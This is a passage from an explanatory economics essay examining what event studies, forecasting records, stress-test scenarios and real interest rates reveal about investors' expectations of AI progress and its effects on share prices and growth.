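In *What do financial markets think of the 2016 election?*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2016) conducted an event study of the first presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, held on the evening of September 26, 2016. An event study compares how prices move around a dated piece of news with how they move on ordinary days.

Between 9 and 11 p.m., the price of a contract on the betting exchange Betfair paying $1 if Clinton won rose from 63 to 69 cents. S&P 500 futures, which trade overnight, rose 0.71%. In the same two hours on earlier Mondays since 2010, the futures' moves had a standard deviation of 0.18%.

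Before an election between two candidates, the index is worth approximately

S = P × S_C + (1 − P) × S_T

where P is the probability that Clinton wins, and S_C and S_T are the index's values if Clinton or Trump wins. If the debate changed P and nothing else, then the change in S equals the change in P times the gap between S_C and S_T. The gap is therefore

0.71% / 0.06 = about 12%

The two economists estimated that the index would stand at 2,229 points if Clinton won (S_C) and 1,975 if Trump won (S_T). After the debate it stood at about 2,150, an average of the two weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A Trump victory would have lowered it by about 8% from that level, and by more if investors had first become surer that Clinton would win. *The "Standard Error" of Event Studies* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2018) reports that four separate pieces of campaign news were consistent with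 a fall of 11% after a surprise Trump victory.

The economists chose a single debate because, over a whole campaign, share prices and a candidate's chances could move together without one affecting the other. A strong economy, for example, might lift share prices and help one candidate.

When Trump won, futures plunged on election night, as the study predicted. But they began to recover at about 2 a.m., and US shares closed higher the next day. By early December the S&P 500 was about 2.5% above its level before the election. Asked on public radio what use such short-lived results were, Wolfers answered, "It's dead right, and I plead guilty," and added that every trader in the financial markets should plead guilty too (WLRN transcript, 2016).

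Investors seem to have changed their minds about what a Trump presidency would involve. Zitzewitz (2016), in *Markets were wary of a Trump presidency. What changed?*, notes that Trump had promised both trade barriers, which would hurt profits, and tax cuts and public works, which would raise them. Infrastructure was the only policy priority in his victory speech. The recovery may also have sustained itself, because a president can raise trade barriers alone but needs Congress for tax cuts, and a crash would have weakened Trump's influence there. The bond market fits this account: the yield on 30-year government bonds rose from 2.63% to 2.88% in one day, the largest daily increase since 1996.

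Zitzewitz also points out that few investors trade overnight, and those who do often misjudge what other investors will think in the morning. The S&P 500 had moved by 3% or more outside normal trading hours on 30 days in the previous eight years. About a fifth of those moves had completely reversed by the next day's close, and another fifth had more than doubled.

The method treated "Trump wins" as an event with one value, S_T, but that value depended on policies that nobody yet knew. "Rapid AI progress" is even vaguer, because Karger and colleagues' scenario describes what AI can do in 2030 but not how governments tax it or how fiercely its suppliers compete. Investors who price the scenario today are guessing at these details, and could revise their guesses quickly once rapid progress arrived.

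Forecasts about which shares would do better than others were fairly accurate in 2016. As investors had predicted, drug companies and private prisons beat the rest of the market, while health insurers lagged. Latin American and East Asian shares and currencies also did badly. This gives some support to Barnett's view that chipmakers' shares are more informative when compared with other shares. But investors reversed their opinion of banks and infrastructure companies, so forecasts based on comparing shares can be wrong too.

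Wolfers and Zitzewitz drew a general warning from the episode: "today's event study may not reveal tomorrow's market expectation."

### The Federal Reserve's 2020 scenarios

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It invents these recessions and does not present them as forecasts, but they are useful here because they combine a condition (very high unemployment) with a share price. Something close to that condition occurred in 2020.

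In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a scenario in which unemployment reached 10% and share prices fell by half. The pandemic soon pushed unemployment past that level, from 3.5% in February to 14.7% in April. The Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020), published in June, therefore added three scenarios in which unemployment peaked at 19.5%, 15.6% and 16.0%. Share prices again fell by about 50% in each scenario.

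Actual unemployment peaked at 14.7% in April, far above the February scenario and slightly below the mildest of the three new ones. Share prices fell by about a third between February and late March but had recovered most of the loss by June. The S&P 500 ended the year about 23% higher than on June 1.

The Federal Reserve carried the large fall in shares over unchanged from the February scenario, according to *Unpacking the Federal Reserve's COVID-19 Sensitivity Analysis* by SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms. The fall therefore did not reflect a new estimate of what mass unemployment would do to the market. The June analysis also left out government support, including payments to households, wider unemployment benefits and the Paycheck Protection Program for businesses (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). That support helped households keep spending and companies stay open.

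A single bad year should also lower share prices only slightly. If a share costs 25 times its annual dividend, losing one year's dividend should lower its price by about 4%. For the price to fall by half, investors must expect lasting damage to profits or start demanding a much higher return.

Citrini Research's memo also pairs mass unemployment with a crash. The experience of 2020 shows that mass unemployment does not have to cause a crash, but it is a weak guide to the effects of AI. Most workers who lost their jobs in the pandemic could expect to work again when businesses reopened, while workers replaced by AI might not. Governments might also be slower to replace the wages of workers who lose their jobs to AI.

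### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast can differ greatly from what the event causes. Rapid AI progress, for example, is more likely when capital is cheap, because companies can then borrow to build data centers. Cheap capital also raises share prices directly.

Suppose that capital is equally likely to be cheap or expensive over the next few years. The chance of rapid progress is 22% if it is cheap and 6% if it is expensive, which averages 14%. A share index will stand at 130 if capital is cheap and at 90 if it is expensive, and AI has no effect on it at all. Someone who learns that progress was rapid should conclude that capital was probably cheap, with a probability of

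(0.5 × 0.22) / 0.14 = 79%

The correct forecast for the index is then about 121 if progress is rapid and, by the same method, about 108 if it is not. The first forecast is 12% higher, even though AI did not raise the index.

The 121 figure is the right one for an investor who wants to know what shares will be worth if progress is rapid, but not for a government that wants to know whether speeding up AI would raise share prices, since in this example it wouldn't. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* draws this distinction between observing an event and causing it. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives the same warning about betting markets, saying that without special care, conditional markets have all the problems of observational studies.

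Forecasts can mislead in the same way when the event is someone's decision. *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of forecasting a company's share price if its chief executive is dismissed or stays. If boards mostly dismiss chief executives when they know the company is in trouble, the forecast for "dismissed" will be low even when a dismissal helps. Forecasts of share prices under AI regulation would be distorted similarly if governments restricted AI only after a serious accident.

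### Conditional trees

Nobody can score a forecast about 2030 for years, but forecasters can look for earlier events that would change their minds about it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find such events when estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability of extinction. They then suggested events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change their estimate, usually one for each of several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. These events form a tree that branches according to whether each one happens. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate a selection of them.

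A question is informative if the answer is uncertain and would change the forecast. The researchers measured this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is zero when an event is certain or impossible, and highest when its probability is 50%. The share of uncertainty that a question should remove is

1 − [q × H(p_yes) + (1 − q) × H(p_no)] / H(p)

where q is the probability that the answer is yes, p is the present forecast, and p_yes and p_no are the forecasts after each answer.

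To apply this to shares, suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the S&P 500 will double by 2035. One question is whether AI will pass a hard programming test by 2028. The forecaster thinks this is 90% likely, and would raise the 30% to 31% if it happened and cut it to 21% if it did not. Another question is whether AI companies' combined profits will pass some threshold by 2028. The forecaster thinks this is 50% likely, and would move to 45% if it happened and 15% if it did not. Learning the answer about profits should remove about 9% of the uncertainty over whether the index will double, compared with only 0.4% for the test.

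In McCaslin and colleagues' study, questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Of the questions the superforecasters rated, the second most informative was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two years until 2030. Yet they expected the answer to remove only 1.7% of their uncertainty about extinction.

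There were so few forecasters that one person's strong opinion sometimes determined a question's average rating. The method was also expensive. The links in a tree need not be causal, so here too AI revenue and share prices could be linked because cheap capital affects both.

A tree for share prices could follow the steps from AI to profits described earlier. Forecasters might give their expectations for the index in 2030 under different levels of AI revenue, profit margins and real interest rates in 2027 and 2028. Their forecasts of those intermediate conditions would give them a track record years before the 2030 forecast could be scored. The answers would also show whether forecasters who disagree about share prices do so because they disagree about AI, competition or interest rates. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends conditional forecasts as a way to draw out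 people's reasoning about disruptive technology when markets cannot produce decent forecasts.

But a question's rating depends on what the forecasters believe its answer would mean. In October 2016, traders would have rated "Will Trump win?" as highly informative about share prices, and most of them would have changed their forecasts in the wrong direction. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check whether their forecasters change their minds as they said they would, but the first of their questions won't resolve until 2030.

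## Did forecasters foresee the AI boom?

Any forecast of how AI will affect share prices depends on how fast AI will improve. Some past forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, and most forecasters underestimated it. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue, but not the growth of the whole economy.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions. By September 2025, when the institute published a study of their accuracy, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities participants gave to results that AI later achieved.

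| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The same burst of progress probably produced all four, so together they favor the experts little more than a single result would. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

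The experts also expected fast progress in other technologies, but they were wrong. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which made these assumptions hard to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than assuming the trend would continue.

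The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction. The test is weak because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

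### A coding score four years early

More recently, the LEAP panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test in 2025, the best model solved none of the hard problems. GPT-5.2 later scored 33%, which the median expert had expected by the end of 2030.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the survey objected that this score came from only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, which made three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so by the reader's count it added only two to what AI could already do. The test's designers also keep changing the problems to stop models from learning the answers in training, and the next set might be harder.

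The objection has some force. The panel forecast a score of 14% for 2026, and a model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck matters more when the forecast is for the best score by any model, because many models take the test.

The panel soon underestimated AI again on a different measure. METR, a research organization, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026, the median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

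Such cases can make forecasters look worse than they are. A forecast for 2030 can be proven too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, even if that happens in 2026, but it can't be proven too high until 2030. So even if half of all forecasts were too low and half too high, a reviewer in 2026 would find mostly the ones that were too low.

Scoring every forecast on a fixed date avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on hard mathematics problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and on machine-learning research tasks. It was too low on hacking and computer use, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88%, against an actual best score of 80.9%).

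These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. The organizers had recruited them mostly through X and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But that half predicted the year's results no more accurately than the others did.

### Todd's review

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

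Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. LEAP's experts had come closer. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

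Todd attributes his errors partly to doubts about whether a recent acceleration would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of ability, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem before answering. The rate for models without this ability is 6 points a year.

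He also misread low test scores. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who expects it to keep gaining two points at each step will predict 10% after three more steps, but it will reach 32% if it keeps doubling. But a score cannot keep doubling as it nears 100%, and some people who overestimated the SWE-bench score had expected the rapid climb to last.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and his newsletter is about AGI. Many of the forecasts he chose were his own, and several were for the end of 2026 or later, so early results could show that they were too low but not that they were too high. But he lists his own misses, and some of the errors are too large for his choice of questions to explain. On the LiveCodeBench Pro problems, he puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, while LEAP's median expert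 expected 14% for 2026.

The record of bold public predictions looks worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their boldness are a poor sample, however, and the site counts a prediction as a miss even if it comes true a year late. A one-year delay reduces the present value of profits by only about 7% for an investor who discounts them at 7% a year.

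### Revenue and company values

Forecasters erred most consistently on AI companies' revenue. The table gives annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research, and AI progress becomes extremely fast.

| Forecast by | Companies | For | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 421 survey participants | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
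| *AI 2027* | OpenAI | 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company | September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd's own forecast was an exception. He expected $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and thinks that may turn out to be too high.

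The 421 participants had an outdated starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, instead of the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the true figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. A smaller group in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* overestimated AI's mathematics score, predicting 65.7%, but still expected revenue of only $16.3 billion.

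Hardly anyone published forecasts of what AI companies would be worth, but *AI 2027* included some. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, checked its forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It predicted that valuations would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI, worth $300 billion when the scenario was published, got there only in October. The forecasts were slightly too pessimistic about revenue and too optimistic about how soon valuations would rise. Strategists made similar errors about the S&P 500 in 2026.

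Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, ten months of progress in the scenario takes about fifteen months in reality.

### Predictions of a crash

The S&P 500 rose by about 16% in 2025, so anyone who predicted that an AI bust would leave it lower at the end of that year was wrong. For the same prediction to be right about 2026, the index would have to fall by more than 6% between December 4 and the end of the month.

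Warnings multiplied in the autumn of 2026. In September, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some Wall Street analysts thought the AI boom in shares was ending. *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (Ma, 2026) described a forecast of a 21% fall in 2027. In early October Joachim Klement, a strategist at the British investment bank Panmure Liberum, predicted that the S&P 500 would fall by 36%, to 5,000, by the end of 2027. His forecast three weeks earlier had been 8,300, according to the Chinese news report *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？* (卞, 2026). Klement worried that the companies building data centers had nearly run out of spare cash while their borrowing costs were rising. He admitted that he might be too early and did not yet advise clients to sell.

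Capital Economics, a research firm, predicts a milder bust. Its economist Vicky Redwood expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10% in 2028 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She thinks share prices will fall before investment does, leaving the S&P 500 at the end of 2027 about 12% below its early-November level. She predicts these losses for investors even though she expects AI to raise US productivity by about 1% a year for several years.

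Redwood calculates that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030, or about 78% a year for four years, to justify the planned spending. She doubts that it will. The three companies in the 2025 survey grew much faster than that, and earlier forecasts of AI revenue were too low, as hers may be. But tenfold growth is harder from $100 billion than it was from $6 billion.

The warnings have been well timed so far, since the index fell after setting its record on October 6. Ma (2026), in *Stock market correction?*, reported on November 21 that one chief investment officer expected the index to rise 45% to 10,000, which implies that it was then near 6,900, 12% below its record. By December 4 it had regained almost half of the loss. None of the forecasts for the end of 2027 can be scored yet, and because the targets range from 5,000 to 10,000, one may come close by luck.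 From 2000 to 2024 the index fell by at least 12% in four calendar years, but by at least 36% only in 2008, so a correct forecast from Klement would be much stronger evidence of skill than one from Redwood.

### Better AI and ordinary growth

Forecasters can misjudge AI's capabilities and still be right about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. If they had known in early 2025 how capable AI would be in late 2026, some would probably have wrongly forecast faster growth. Their low expectations for AI's capabilities may have hidden a tendency to overestimate how much AI of a given ability affects the economy.

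Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on revenue. The 421 participants were roughly right about AI's abilities in 2025 but expected only half the actual revenue, so they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI of that ability. Revenue can exceed forecasts without visibly affecting economic growth because it is still small relative to the economy. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 equals about 0.3% of US output, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

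Suppose the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues corrected for this record by doubling their 14% probability of rapid AI progress. If they kept the same growth forecast for each scenario, their average forecast for growth to 2030 would rise only from 2.5% to 2.6%. In the earlier illustration, becoming certain of rapid progress changed share prices by between −6% and 24%. Raising the probability from 14% to 28% is about a sixth of the increase needed to reach certainty, so it would change share prices by between −1% and 4%. The effect would be much larger only if the economists were also wrong about growth under rapid progress, and no forecast scored so far tests that.

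## Do interest rates show that markets expect transformative AI?

Because share prices are so hard to interpret, Chow and colleagues used long-term real interest rates to work out what investors believed about AI. The argument in their January 2023 essay has five steps:

1. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow.
2. So do people who expect to die soon.
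3. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, long-term real interest rates should rise in both cases.
4. Long-term real rates were low.
5. Investors therefore expected neither explosive growth nor extinction soon, or the market was badly wrong.

The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. At that rate, an investor who lends £100 gets back about £30 of purchasing power after fifty years. Someone who expected to be much richer, or dead, by then would have little reason to accept that return.

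The argument works whether AI progress is sudden or gradual, as long as the growth or the catastrophe arrives before the bond matures. It applies only to long-term rates, because central banks control short-term rates, and raising them slows growth.

Companies' behavior could strengthen the effect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a prediction that AI will push rates up partly because businesses will have to invest heavily to use it. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that good news can lead companies to postpone irreversible investments, which would temporarily reduce borrowing.

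Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders drew a similar conclusion from markets in 2023. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1% and argued that investors also gave it a low chance.

### Adding extinction to the Ramsey rule

To include extinction in the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, let δ be the probability that humanity dies out in a given year. A lender then has only a 1 − δ chance of being alive to enjoy the repayment, and needs a higher rate to make up for it. When δ is small, the rate has to rise by about δ:

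r = ρ + δ + γg

If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, as before, and growth is 2%, a 2% annual risk raises the real rate from 3% to 5%. Without that risk, growth of 30% would raise the rate to 31%.

An annual extinction risk of 2% is very high, since it adds up to a 45% chance of extinction within thirty years. A 10% chance over the same period corresponds to an annual risk of only about 0.35%, which would raise the rate from 3% to 3.35%. That change would be easy to miss, because the US 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022 alone.

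### A small chance of explosive growth

Suppose investors see a 90% chance that growth will remain at 2%, with an interest rate of 3%, and a 10% chance that it will jump to 30% and stay there, with an interest rate of 31%. Investors average what a bond is worth to them in each future, not the interest rates, so it would be wrong to calculate today's rate as 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 31%, or 5.8%.

A promise of $100 in thirty years is worth $41.20 today at a rate of 3% and three cents at 31%. With a 90% chance of the first rate and a 10% chance of the second, which reflects explosive growth, the promise is worth $37.08, equivalent to a rate of about 3.4%. The chance of explosive growth therefore raises the 30-year rate by less than 0.4 percentage points, almost exactly as much as a 10% chance of extinction would. In both cases, there is a 10% chance that the payment will be nearly worthless to its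 owner, so the bond loses about a tenth of its value, spread over thirty years. For a one-year bond, the rate is 5.2%, much closer to the probability-weighted average of the two rates, 5.8%.

Chow and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation. They assumed growth of 1.8% until transformative AI arrives, then a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. The table shows how much different arrival dates would add to the 30-year real rate. The middle column, which is not in the essay, converts each forecast into an average annual chance.

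| Chance of transformative AI | Average annual chance | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 2.8% | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 12.9% | 13.0 points |

In every row, the rise is close to the annual chance of transformation. It barely depends on whether the AI turns out well, so interest rates could show that investors expect a transformation, but not whether they expect it to be good. In the 45% case, which follows a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

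The last two rows are the essay's strongest evidence. Real rates in its data never rose above 5%, so it is very unlikely that investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years.

The case against more moderate expectations of transformative AI is weaker. Without any AI, the model predicts a 30-year real rate of 2.8%, but the actual rate was 1.6%. That error is larger than the entire effect the model predicts from a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The three economists reply that the change in the rate matters more than its level, and that adding other motives for saving would lower the predicted level. But interpreting the change requires knowing what the rate would have been without AI. The two-point rise during 2022 is about what the model would produce if investors had gone from ruling out transformative AI to giving it a one-in-three chance by 2043. The economists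 instead attribute the rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, which is very probably right but can't be determined from interest rates alone.

### Do real rates follow expected growth?

The theory is of little use if real rates do not respond to growth in practice. Andrews and Farboodi cite five earlier studies that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates. Those studies used short-term rates, cruder measures of inflation, or both. Many subtracted an inflation forecast based only on past inflation, which is very inaccurate when inflation is changing fast.

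Chow and colleagues first compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds with economic growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. They had data for the United States from 1999, Britain from 1985, Australia from 1995 and Canada from 1991. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. However, the data cover only about ten full decades that do not overlap, and several of those are the same decade in different countries.

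Their larger test used surveys by the firm Consensus Economics, which asks professional forecasters in 89 countries for their ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation. For countries with inflation-linked bonds, they took the real rate from the bonds' yields. Elsewhere they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. They also removed an estimate of the risk that the government would default, based on the price of insurance against it. Then they fitted the equation

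r = α + β × expected growth

once using the levels of both variables and again using their changes over time. If nothing else influenced both, β would be an estimate of γ. These are the results for expected growth in output:

| | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Change since the previous survey | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.33 |
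| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.89 |

All eight numbers in the table are positive and statistically significant, and so are the results for expected consumption growth. For each additional percentage point of growth that forecasters expected, real rates tended to be between a fifth of a point and one point higher. The economists trust the results for changes more, because errors in measuring a country's default risk partly cancel out. If expected growth jumped from 2% to 30%, even the smallest number in the table would imply a rise of about five points in the ten-year rate.

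But that calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. To reduce noise, the economists removed cases where expected growth had changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The remaining cases were small revisions to ordinary forecasts, while explosive growth would be a revision of 28 percentage points.

Expected growth also explains little of the variation in interest rates. It accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the levels of inflation-linked yields, but only 1% in the larger sample of ordinary bonds, and at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. Other factors account for the rest, and some of them could affect both growth expectations and rates. In an aging country, for example, people save more for retirement while the workforce shrinks, so real rates and growth forecasts could fall together even if neither influenced the other.

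The November 2023 version of the paper proposed to deal with this by studying how rates respond when new patents raise expectations of growth, but that test was unfinished. The abstract of a December 2024 version, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), says that higher expected growth causes higher real rates.

### Do people save less when they expect to die?

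Nobody has measured how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction, because nobody knows how that risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues instead rely on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Participants in an experiment, also in Malawi, invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

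These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect a shorter life. But one person's illness does not affect the interest rate, and most of the studies measured education or livestock rather than lending. People who expect to die early may also still save for their children. Extinction would remove that motive, so expecting it could reduce saving more than these studies suggest.

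The Cold War ought to be a better test, since millions of people feared nuclear war at the same time, but the three economists contradict themselves about it. Their essay reports that people who thought war more likely saved less, but their paper reports mostly that these people saved more.

### Disasters that people survive

AI could also cause a disaster that leaves people alive but much poorer, and fear of that lowers real rates. Suppose that the disaster would halve everyone's consumption and that γ is 2. An extra dollar would then be worth four times as much as usual, and a bond that still paid in full would be a very good thing to own. With a 2% chance of such a disaster in the coming year, the value of next year's payment is multiplied by

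0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.06

which lowers the one-year rate by about six points. A 2% chance of extinction raises it by only two. If investors feared both, a disaster a third as likely as extinction would be enough to cancel the effect of extinction on the rate.

Chow and colleagues accept that the risk of disasters short of extinction is thought to lower real rates, so their conclusion that low rates mean little fear of AI holds only for people who think a catastrophe would kill everyone. Someone who worries about AI-assisted wars or financial collapse would want to own more safe bonds.

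Ordinary uncertainty about growth has a similar effect, because people save as a precaution against being poor. If growth varies randomly from year to year with a variance of V, the rule becomes

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²V

At γ = 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the rate by six percentage points. Annual growth would need a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points to cancel that increase, far more than any rich country experiences in normal times.

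But the main uncertainty about AI is whether growth will be faster or slower for decades, and this uncertainty builds up over time. For a 30-year bond, uncertainty of only about 3.2 points in the average growth rate would cancel the same six-point rise. An investor this uncertain would expect 5% growth a year but see about a 6% chance that people will be poorer in thirty years than they are now. Some people who expect AI to replace most workers may believe something like this about their own future.

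### Competing to own AI

The first step of the argument assumes that people who expect faster growth will save less. They might instead save more, to own assets before AI takes away their wages. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modeled this motive and found that saving and interest rates could rise together.

In the model, every household works, saves and knows that transformative AI may arrive. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human work. The wages that people used to earn now go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labor depends on its wealth at that moment:

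share = (household's wealth / average wealth)^λ

with the shares scaled to add up to the total. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same share, and the model works like Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more wealth than another gets 10% more AI labor. At λ = 2, a household with twice the wealth gets four times as much.

Every household therefore tries to save more than the others before AI arrives. Since they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, nobody gains a larger share in return for the consumption they gave up. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

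Interest rates rise because only capital, such as machines and buildings, counts as wealth when the AI labor is shared out. A household that holds bonds instead falls behind, so bonds have to pay more to attract anyone. These are the model's rates in the first year, using two forecasts of when AI will arrive:

| | One-year rate, λ = 0 | One-year rate, λ = 1 | 30-year rate, λ = 0 | 30-year rate, λ = 1 |
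|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus forecast | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Raising λ further makes less difference. At λ = 4, the one-year rate under the Metaculus forecast is 18.5%.

If the model were right, low interest rates would be even stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI. But it predicts that households will save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. It also assumes that every household believes forecasts made by people who follow AI closely.

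The model's treatment of bonds may be a bigger problem. A rich person who owns government bonds can sell them and buy shares in an AI company, so bonds should help in the competition too. If the model counted bonds as much as capital, their interest rate would equal the return on capital, which falls as households save more. The same competition could then lower interest rates instead of raising them.

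### Who gets richer?

A second paper by Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion, that AGI could lower interest rates. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe real rate falls to nearly zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract.

The difference is that some people in this model live on their wages and cannot buy risky assets. They expect AI to take their income, so they save as much as they can through safe lending, their only option. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca regards the two papers as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities.

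In the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate depends on how fast bondholders expect their own consumption to grow. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, total growth of 11% a year would imply a real rate of 12% if bondholders expected their consumption to grow at the same pace, but the rate would be zero if they expected it to shrink by 1% a year.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection in their essay. They argued that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so even if only a small elite expects to become extremely wealthy, its wish to spend early will push interest rates up. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

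The first reply is convincing if the future winners can borrow freely. In Maresca's second model, anyone who could borrow at close to zero to buy shares would earn more than 20% a year on average. The rate can stay near zero only if too few people do this, because they can't borrow enough or fear the losses if AI disappoints. The second reply is weaker, since growth of 11% is much slower than 30%, and its gains could more easily go to a minority.

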